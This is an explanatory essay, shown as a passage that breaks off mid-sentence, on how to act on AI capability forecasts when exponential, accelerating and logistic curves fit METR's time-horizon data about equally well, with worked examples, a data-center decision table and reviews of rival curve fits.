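# Acting on AI trend forecasts that past data cannot tell apart

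## The decision problem and the trends it rests on

Most forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) extend a curve fitted to past measurements, such as the computing power used to train each new model or the difficulty of the tasks it completes. Several types of curve fit the past data about equally well but give different forecasts. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared eight curves on four measures of capability. It found strong signs of a speed-up on three of the measures but could not determine a growth rate, because more than one curve did well. Governments, companies and investors still act on such forecasts because many of their decisions take effect years later.

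A company planning a data center that will open in 2028 has to order grid connections, buildings and chips late in 2026. If AI systems can do far more paid work by 2028, a small site will have to turn customers away, but if progress stalls, the company will be paying for a large site that is half empty. A regulator drafting a rule in 2026 that takes effect in 2028 has a similar problem, because the rule must set testing duties for systems that nobody has built yet. Both have to decide before the 2028 data exist. Investors and companies already act on AI trends. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors searching a single chart of AI capability for hints that the boom is tapering off or accelerating, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope that the chart keeps climbing.

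### Compute, data and capability

These forecasts rest on three kinds of trend, two of which, compute and data, describe what goes into AI systems. Compute is the amount of computation that developers use to train or run the systems, or the hardware that supplies it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in leading training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Data is the text and other material from which a model learns. Epoch AI estimated in the same period that the training sets of language models were growing by a factor of slightly less than four each year. Both estimates are now two years old. Whether this growth can continue depends partly on physical supply. In work that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extrapolated compute, electric power and data to 2030 and judged the bottlenecks it examined "likely to be surmountable".

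The remaining trend is capability, meaning what the finished systems can do. It matters most to the builder and the regulator, and it is the hardest to measure because it has no natural unit. The most quoted measure is the time horizon used by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. Citing The Information's coverage of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached about one human work week.

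### How METR derives a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It first assigns each model a horizon, then fits a trend to the horizons of many models.

The data come from a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 2025 paper used 170. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a trading simulator so that it runs thirty times faster. For most tasks, researchers time skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and use the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where no usable human time exists, they estimate one. Each AI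 model then tries each task several times, about eight in the original study, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, with a gradual change in between. METR describes that change with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1. In the form that METR still used in 2026, a little rearranged, the probability that a model completes a task of length $t$ is

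$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ and $\beta$ are parameters fitted separately for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The exponent $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. With $\beta$ at 0.86 and a horizon of two hours, for example, the model would pass 24-minute tasks 80% of the time and ten-hour tasks 20% of the time. Its 80% horizon would be five times shorter than its 50% horizon, close to the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues observed.

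A two-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against taking it as the time an AI system can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

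In the second stage, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days) between GPT-2 in 2019, at two seconds, and o3 in 2025, at 110 minutes. Press accounts, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), sometimes give the original chart's doubling time as four months. That is closer to the pace of the later models. Using 2024 releases alone, the 2025 paper found a doubling time of 143 days.

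The slope of this line is more certain than any single point on it. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. But many of the errors are common to all models. If every human time in the task set were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the line would sit higher with the same slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope could still be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, a bias the check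 did not cover.

### Log scales and doubling times

On an ordinary scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale they stand for equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. A straight line on such a chart climbs the same distance every month, which means that the quantity grows by the same factor every month. That is what exponential growth is. In symbols, if

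$$\log h(T) = a + bT$$

with natural logarithms and $T$ for the calendar date, then $h(T) = e^{a}e^{bT}$, and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$, about 0.69 divided by the slope. It does not depend on $T$. Only an exponential trend has a single doubling time; on any other curve the figure describes one stretch of the record.

Changes in doubling time that look small make a large difference to annual growth. A doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, while a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's previous revision of the task set, gives similar figures, with growth of about tenfold a year now and about threefold a year before 2024.

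The other capability measure forecasters rely on is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. It does this by jointly estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

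The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The ECI chart's axis is not logarithmic, but its straight line describes growth similar to METR's. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one about every 4.3 months. The same progress can therefore look linear in one unit and exponential in another. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* that the spacing of the ECI's vertical axis depends on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A claim that AI progress is "accelerating" therefore needs to name its scale, which here is the time horizon.

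### Steady, accelerating and flattening

In the steady case, the horizon keeps doubling at a constant interval. On METR's chart the line stays straight.

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the line on the log chart bends upward. People usually expect this because AI systems help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the idea some support, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. However, a single increase in speed is also compatible with a new, steeper straight line.

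In the flattening case, the horizon follows a logistic curve over calendar time. Growth looks exponential at first, then each doubling takes longer, and the horizon eventually approaches a ceiling. (METR's success curve is also logistic, but it is plotted against task length and implies nothing about a ceiling on progress.) Growth can also slow without flattening. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If the horizon then went back to doubling every seven months and stayed at that pace, growth would still be exponential, with no ceiling.

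### The decision, stated formally

The builder's problem has five parts. There is a set of actions $a$, here the sizes of site it could order. There is a set of cases $s$: steady, accelerating, flattening. For each pair there is a cost $C(a,s)$, the cost of having chosen $a$ if $s$ turns out to be true. Each case has a probability $p_s$, and the three probabilities add up to one. Finally there is a lead time $L$, the time between the decision and the moment when its effects are in place. If the builder trusts its probabilities, the simplest rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost,

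$$\sum_s p_s\, C(a,s)$$

The lead time affects the costs because they depend on where the trend stands when the site opens. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today. After 24 months of doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. With a doubling every 207 days, it would be about 460 hours, or less than three months. Both are steady trends at measured rates, but the resulting horizons differ by nearly a factor of nine. If the builder could open a site in three months, they would differ by a factor of only 1.3, so the builder would hardly need a forecast.

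The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units. They count construction, idle halls and lost business.

| Site | Flattening | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Medium | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Large | 45 | 35 | 30 |

Such a table is harder to fill in for a real project than its layout suggests, because customers pay for useful work and benchmarks are only a proxy for it. Two people who agree on the benchmark curve could therefore still disagree about the costs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that AI models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively.

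Disagreement about the curve matters only if the best action differs between cases. It does in the table, where the small site is cheapest if progress flattens, the medium one if it stays steady, and the large one if it accelerates. If the local grid could power only a small site, the builder would order that one whichever curve was right. A regulator may also have options that don't depend on the curve, such as requiring reports of serious incidents, if that requirement is a small burden and worth having in all three cases.

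Even when the best action depends on which trend holds, people can disagree considerably about the trends' probabilities and still make the same choice. An adviser who gives flattening 40%, steady 40% and accelerating 20% gets expected costs of 28 for the small site, 26 for the medium and 38 for the large. A colleague who expects much faster progress, at 10%, 50% and 40%, gets 40, 28.5 and 34. Both should order the medium site. If the colleague goes as far as 10%, 20% and 70%, the large site becomes the better choice, with an expected cost of 32.5 against 34.5 for the medium.

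Some mistakes are so harmful that even a modest probability of making one should rule an action out. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's Anthropic assessment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says it is unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control over its future during 2027. He rejects both plans that assume more time than that and plans that bet on 2027 with no fallback if progress takes longer.

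## Why different curves fit the same past

An exponential trend, an accelerating one and one that levels off can for years be so close that measurement error hides the difference. Each has a simple formula, and the formulas show how long the curves stay close.

### A logistic curve far below its ceiling

Let $h_0$ be the horizon today and $t$ the time from today (in METR's success formula, $t$ stood for the length of a task). In the steady case the horizon grows at a constant rate $r$, so $h(t) = h_0e^{rt}$. The flattening case has one more parameter, the ceiling $K$, and its growth rate falls as the horizon approaches that ceiling:

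$$\frac{dh}{dt} = r\left(1-\frac{h}{K}\right)h$$

The solution is

$$h(t) = h_0e^{rt}\times\frac{1}{1+\frac{h_0}{K}\left(e^{rt}-1\right)}$$

The two cases differ only in the fraction. If the ceiling is far above today's horizon, $h_0/K$ is tiny and the fraction stays near one for a long time. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) therefore treats the exponential as a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling.

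A little rearranging shows how far the logistic curve falls short of the exponential. As a fraction of the exponential's value, the shortfall is

$$\frac{h-h_0}{K-h_0}$$

which is the share of the way from start to ceiling that the curve has already covered. A curve that began far below its ceiling is therefore only about 10% short when it reaches a tenth of the ceiling. If the horizon doubles every four months, 10% short means about 18 days late. On a log chart that runs from seconds to days, nobody would notice, and a slightly delayed model release could have the same effect.

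When a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, it is 50% below the exponential it matched early on, or one doubling behind. This is also its inflection point, so someone who tracked only the hours gained each month would see the gains keep growing until then.

### An accelerating curve in its early years

Suppose instead that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, from $r$ today to $re^{gt}$ at time $t$. Adding up the growth gives

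$$\ln h(t) = \ln h_0 + \frac{r}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right) = \ln h_0 + rt + \frac{rg}{2}t^2 + \dots$$

This is a double exponential, because its exponent contains another exponential. The terms $\ln h_0 + rt$ give the straight line of the steady case. The acceleration appears only in the later terms, which are small as long as $gt$ is small.

If a horizon doubles every four months at first and its growth rate rises by 10% a year, it will be 11% above a steady four-month doubling trend after one year and 2.7 times as high as that trend after three. This comparison makes the curves look easier to tell apart than they are, because it holds the steady trend's slope fixed. Someone fitting a line to the data would adjust the slope, and a suitably tilted line stays within 6% of the accelerating curve throughout the first two years.

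### Three forecasts from the same starting point

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. All three cases start today with a horizon of 16 hours. In the steady case, the horizon doubles every four months. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. In the flattening case, the growth rate $r$ is the same as in the steady case, but the horizon has a ceiling of 500 hours, about three months of full-time work.

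| Months from today | Flattening (hours) | Steady (hours) | Accelerating (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43 | 45 | 47 |
| 12 | 105 | 128 | 167 |
| 24 | 340 | 1,020 | 6,600 |
| 36 | 470 | 8,200 | 60 million |

After 12 months, the highest figure is 1.6 times the lowest. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 13, so one such measurement could not distinguish the cases. Measuring several models would help somewhat, because the errors they share shift the whole curve without changing its shape. By month 24, when a data center ordered today might open, the highest figure is 19 times the lowest.

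If we run the same curves backward, the flattening curve is never more than about 3% away from the steady one, so even a very long record would hardly help a forecaster detect the ceiling. The accelerating curve is also hard to identify from past data. It puts the horizon of two years ago at 44 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for the steady curve, but a different steady trend, with a doubling time of 5.4 months, would stay within 10% of it over those two years. A forecaster who fitted that trend and extended it would expect a horizon of about 320 hours in month 24, a twentieth of what the accelerating curve gives.

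The accelerating curve also has a peculiar end. Its doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the sum of that endless series is $4/(1-0.9) = 40$ months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon at that date. (The double exponential stays finite at every date, because its growth rate rises with the calendar. Here the growth rate rises with every doubling, so each speed-up brings the next one closer.)

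The assumption that doublings keep getting shorter has to fail before month 40, when the horizon would become infinite. By month 36 the horizon would already be doubling every 12 days. A model that passed 60% of tasks at every length would have no finite 50% horizon but would still fail often, so an infinite horizon does not imply an infinitely capable machine. The curve could still be right for its first two years despite its impossible ending, since the steady curve would also reach absurd values if it ran long enough.

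### Extra parameters

Because the exponential is a special case of the logistic curve, the best logistic fit can never be worse than the best exponential one. At worst, the fitted ceiling is so high that it has no effect. The double exponential has the same advantage, since setting $g$ to zero turns it back into an exponential. A better fit is therefore evidence for one of these curves over the exponential only if the improvement is larger than random errors in the data would produce.

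A curve that fits past data much better than another may still forecast badly. To value Facebook before its stock market listing, Cauwels and Sornette (2011), in *Quis pendit ipsa pretia*, fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to 15 published counts of its users, from 1 million in December 2004 to 750 million in July 2011. The exponential's fitting error was 0.16 and the logistic's was 0.020, and they rejected the exponential at a significance level below 0.001. The best logistic fit had a ceiling of 0.84 billion users. For their "extreme growth" scenario they used 1.82 billion, the upper 95% confidence limit. In December 2023 Facebook had 2.11 billion daily users, according to Meta, and 3.07 billion monthly users, according to Shacknews' *Facebook (META) reports 3.07 billion monthly active users (MAUs) in Q4 2023* (2024).

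Cauwels and Sornette were right that growth would slow. On an exponential curve, Facebook would have had more users than the world has people before the end of 2012. But they tested only a logistic curve against an exponential one, and rejecting the exponential did not rule out any other curve that slows. Their confidence limits covered uncertainty about the logistic curve's ceiling, but not about whether growth was logistic. The evidence of a slowdown also came from only the last two counts.

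Adding parameters also risks overfitting, where the curve fits noise in the data as well as the trend. A polynomial with 15 coefficients would pass through all 15 Facebook counts exactly but would probably be useless for predicting 2012. Forecasters usually guard against this with a held-out test, in which they fit the curve to the older data and check it against the newer data. This catches overfitting, but it is less helpful for detecting a ceiling, because an exponential and a logistic curve will both pass if all the data come from well below the ceiling.

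### Raw scale or log scale

Most fitting programs minimize the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the data. Those distances are measured in hours on the raw scale and as ratios on the log scale, so the choice of scale can change which curve fits best.

A least-squares fit to METR's data on the raw scale would mostly fit the newest models and almost ignore the rest. If a curve missed GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes by 10% each, the errors would be 0.2 seconds and 11 minutes. Once squared, the o3 error would count about 11 million times as much. If one model appeared at each doubling of the time horizon and the curve missed each by the same percentage, the newest model would account for three quarters of the total squared error, and the newest two for 94%. METR fits its line on the log scale, where equal percentage misses count equally. Cauwels and Sornette got a similar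 effect by dividing each miss by the fitted value.

The log scale suits data whose errors grow in proportion to the values, as they roughly do with time horizons. On the raw scale, one lucky or unlucky result for the newest model could decide whether the trend seems to be accelerating or flattening. Curves should also be fitted on the same scale before they are compared. If someone fits an accelerating curve in hours and an exponential in logs, then scores both in hours, the comparison favors the accelerating curve because only its parameters were chosen to do well on that score.

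### Estimating a ceiling before the curve bends

Researchers can use simulations to measure the error in a fitted ceiling because they know the true one. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier took points from an S-curve, added random errors and refitted the curve as more points arrived. The estimates were very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong with more than 40 points, when growth had become roughly linear. The fit matched the true curve only once the data began to level off. This single example shows that the problem can persist for a long time, but not how large the error usually is.

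Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to show that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, at 90% confidence. The uncertainty can be much smaller when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) gives an uncertainty of 2.8%, at 95% confidence, for US crude oil produced by the traditional method, where the data cover 85% of the curve.

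These figures are hard to apply to AI. METR's errors on single models are far larger than 10%. A forecaster also has to know that the data cover half of the curve, which requires a good idea of the ceiling. In the illustration, today's 16 hours are 3% of the way up the flattening curve, which reaches its halfway point only in month 20. The builder of a site that has to open in month 24 would have placed its orders long before month 20. Theodore Modis notes in his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a review by 80 specialists, that some forecasters trust no estimate made before the midpoint.

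Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why it is hard to estimate a curve's ceiling from early data. The ceiling affects growth only through the damping term, which in the logistic equation is $1 - h/K$, where $h$ is the current level and $K$ is the ceiling. While $h$ is small, that term is close to one whatever the ceiling is, so early data are useful for estimating the growth rate and little else. Three perfect measurements would still be enough to determine all three parameters of a logistic curve. But *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data were noisy and came only from the early and middle parts of the curve.

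In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues sampled five noisy points from the first 27% of the climb to a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from them. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But before seeing any data, they assumed the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, the correct answer, so the starting assumption may explain much of why the estimates came out close.

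Damping can also begin abruptly. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slow down only after that. Below that level, no one could tell a low ceiling from a high one, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. Real processes can behave in much the same way if the early growth comes from an unrepresentative group. The paper simulates two epidemics in a population where 10% of people differ from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Case numbers in the two epidemics are the same for about 18 days and then move far apart, because the early cases provide almost no information about the other 90%.

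When estimates of an S-curve's ceiling are wrong, they tend to be too low. Modis (2007) reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that, in his experience, every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as its constraints allow, and noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points the most weight. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current level, with the inflection point close to the present.

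In the early twentieth century, the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States, with a midpoint in 1914. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) calculates that the curve implies 191 million people in 2020, but the census that year counted 331 million. Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic were also too low. One published in July 2020 put total infections worldwide at 14.12 million. By the time Sandberg and colleagues cited it, the count was at least ten times higher.

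Better statistics can do little to tell these curves apart, but knowledge from outside the data can help by showing where growth must stop. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a phone maker can count its potential customers. Modis wants forecasters to have a reason for expecting an S-curve, namely that something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. For AI time horizons, nobody has an independent figure for the ceiling, or proof that there is one.

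### Goodman's riddle

Statisticians call two hypotheses observationally equivalent if they predict the same data over the period observed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Before that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. The same observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. In the same way, data from before 2027 cannot distinguish a trend that stays exponential from one that is exponential until 2027 and flat afterwards.

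The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which can make the word seem artificial. Goodman replied that the need for a date depends on the language one starts from. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need a date to define "green".

A forecast made by extending a straight line on a chart depends on the choice of vertical axis, because each of the three cases is straight on a different one. The steady case is straight when the axis shows $\log h$, the flattening case when it shows $\log\big(h/(K-h)\big)$, and the accelerating case in the illustration when it shows $h^{-0.152}$. This last line falls to zero in month 40.

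Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that have been used successfully in past predictions, which favors "green". This helps less here because forecasters have long used both exponentials, for computer chips, and logistic curves, for the spread of new products, and both have had successes. Data can eliminate some curves. For example, a model with a horizon of 16 hours rules out a ceiling of 10 hours. To choose among the remaining curves, a forecaster needs something besides the trend data, such as knowledge of what produces the growth or a judgment about which kinds of curve are more common.

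## What rival fits to AI capability data have found

Since 2025, researchers have fitted all three kinds of curve to AI capability data, most often to METR's time horizons. They disagree about which curve fits best, largely because they chose different data and scored the fits differently.

### METR's exponential and a hyperbolic challenger

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fitted well with only two parameters. It explained at least 96% of the variation in the log horizons (R² ≥ 0.96) in every version of the data they used. A straight line in raw hours and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. They also considered a double exponential and a logistic curve, but thought the extra parameters would be more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast, because they had only 12 frontier models in six years of data. They added that,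 without any sign of the horizon leveling off, it was "essentially impossible to predict" whether or when it would plateau.

A high R² is weak evidence of steady growth. If the growth rate had doubled gradually between 2019 and 2025, a straight line fitted to noise-free log horizons would still have an R² of about 0.99.

The team had already seen that the slope depended heavily on the period. Their first data covered two models from 2023 and seven from 2024. The horizon doubled about every six months over both years but about every three months in 2024 alone. They then wrote 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the record back to 2019. The longer record gave a steadier slope, partly because it averaged over years in which the pace may have changed. An early version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put growth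 since 2023 within 11% of the long-run rate. The current version puts it about 20% above that rate, a difference it reports as within the margin of error.

Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run line to forecast a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, around mid-2029, with an 80% confidence interval about two years wide. That interval reflects noise in the tasks, the attempts and the choice of models, but not any future change in the trend, which they counted among the main sources of their uncertainty.

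After METR added GPT-5 to its chart in 2025, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers publish, claimed that a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in the near future, fitted METR's data better than an exponential. In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than ...*, a user called gjm explained that this result arose because the post had fitted the hyperbolic curve to raw time horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on raw horizons. The total squared errors were 0.21 for the hyperbolic curve and 1.29 for the exponential. Fitting the exponential to raw horizons as well reduced its error to 0.11, while fitting the hyperbolic curve to logarithms raised its error to 6.9. The exponential was therefore better on both scales, and the original poster accepted the correction.

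gjm also tried a double exponential and an S-curve. By eye, both fitted as well as the exponential, and the S-curve had a lower error, as one would expect from its extra parameters. One predicted much faster growth than the exponential and the other much slower.

### Four shapes with nearly equal scores

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, is a more thorough comparison. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties together, with AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the reanalysis lets their difficulty vary. In its fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

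The main analysis used METR's current task set and covered models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It assumed that ability follows one of four shapes over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve. Ability is measured on a logarithmic scale of task length, so the straight line is the steady case and the quadratic is an accelerating one. The power law can bend either way, and it bent upward when fitted to the data. The S-curve levels off, but it is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, so it differs from the flattening case above, which is a logistic in hours.

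All four shapes had a Brier score of 0.067. This is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. (Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25.) On a second measure, ELPD-LOO, they differed by at most about six points. The name stands for "expected log pointwise predictive density, leave-one-out", and the formula is

$$\text{ELPD-LOO} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

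Here $y_i$ is one result and $y_{-i}$ is all the others. For each result, the analyst fits the model to the others, takes the logarithm of the probability it then gives that result, and adds up these logarithms. A higher total means better predictions.

A six-point lead means that one curve assigned the full set of left-out results about 400 times the probability that another did, since $e^6$ is about 400. But the lead is the sum of many small gains and losses, and it could easily have come out differently with other tasks. Its standard error is $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation of the individual differences, where $n$ is the number of results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 results favor one curve by an average of 0.003 each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lead is then 6 with a standard error of about 4.5, so it could well be luck.

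ELPD-LOO is also a lenient test of a trend. The reanalysis gives each AI model its own ability, which can lie above or below the curve. If the test leaves out one result at a time, as is usual, the AI model's results on all the other tasks still determine its ability fairly well, whatever the curve, so four very different curves could score about the same. Leaving out whole AI models, or all results after a certain date, would be a harder test.

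The curves give quite different dates from one another for two milestones, time horizons of one month and 125 years at 50% success. The 125-year horizon is roughly the level at which coding becomes fully automated in the AI Futures forecasting model.

| Shape | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
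| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | | almost never | |

Going from one month to 125 years takes between ten and eleven doublings. These take almost four years on the straight line, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic. The intervals are too narrow, as the post concedes, because they treat the human task times as exact. Each interval also assumes that the shape of its fit is correct.

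The post's author also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, which expresses what the analyst believes beforehand, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The posterior for the date of the infinite value was almost the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about that date, and any date quoted from this fit would mainly reflect the starting assumption. AI coding tools chose the priors in the reanalysis, and the author judged them reasonable but did not check how much the results depended on them.

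A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then merged METR's old and new data and fitted all four shapes again. The ELPD-LOO scores differed by only about three points, so the longer record did not show which shape fits best. The merged data also had a kink shortly before the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The author preferred to leave the older models out.

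In a comment on the post, the data science student Tomas Korenblit described a fit that allows for such a kink, using two straight lines that meet at a date estimated from the data. The lines met in early 2024, and the second was nearly eight times as steep as the first. This fit was compared with a single straight line by stacking, which weights two sets of predictions to make their blend as accurate as possible. The two-line fit received 64% of the weight, which is not the probability that the break is real. Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

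People often argue about the reanalysis's 80% horizons, which are much further apart than its fits. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and the reanalysis gave about five minutes. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. But the shape of the curve matters more for the date of a distant milestone. The reanalysis defines the 80% horizon in two ways, and the stricter definition delays the 125-year milestone by 10 months on the quadratic and 20 months on the straight line. Under that definition, the two curves reach the milestone 44 months apart.

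### A logistic curve that was already past its midpoint

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data support a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set records on METR's measure, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. If that was right, the horizon was already growing by fewer minutes each month when the paper appeared in February 2026.

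They compared this curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a two-part model. The table below gives each error in squared minutes, with its square root in the last column. (If the errors were in squared hours, the single logistic would typically be off by five hours, which is impossible for such a close fit when GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours.)

| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error | Typical miss, minutes |
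|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Squared error in raw time | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part, logistic | Likelihood of passes and fails | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part, spline | Likelihood of passes and fails | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part, exponential | Likelihood of passes and fails | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve whose parameters were chosen to minimize that error. The errors were also measured on the same 15 models used to fit the curves, and the logistic has three parameters where the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they could not test the curves on new data. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have proved it.

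They are less accurate about the study they criticize. According to them, METR ruled out a near-term plateau because its own logistic fit had an inflection point far in the future. Kwa and colleagues make no such claim in the current version of the study, and say only that nobody could predict a plateau from the data.

The two-part model has more of an argument behind it. It separates the ability of the base model from the gain due to reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first model of this kind. For a model released on date $d$, the horizon is

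$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

where $b$ is base ability, $r$ is reasoning ability, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. For models without reasoning, $r$ is zero. In the preferred version, $b$ and $r$ are both logistic curves. The base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The second date was still four months away when the paper appeared, so it has the weakness of any midpoint estimated before the data reach it.

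The idea is that one technology can take over as another runs out, and the total can look exponential for as long as this continues. Ge and colleagues support it with a theorem about $k$ technologies whose logistic curves have evenly spaced inflection points and multiply together:

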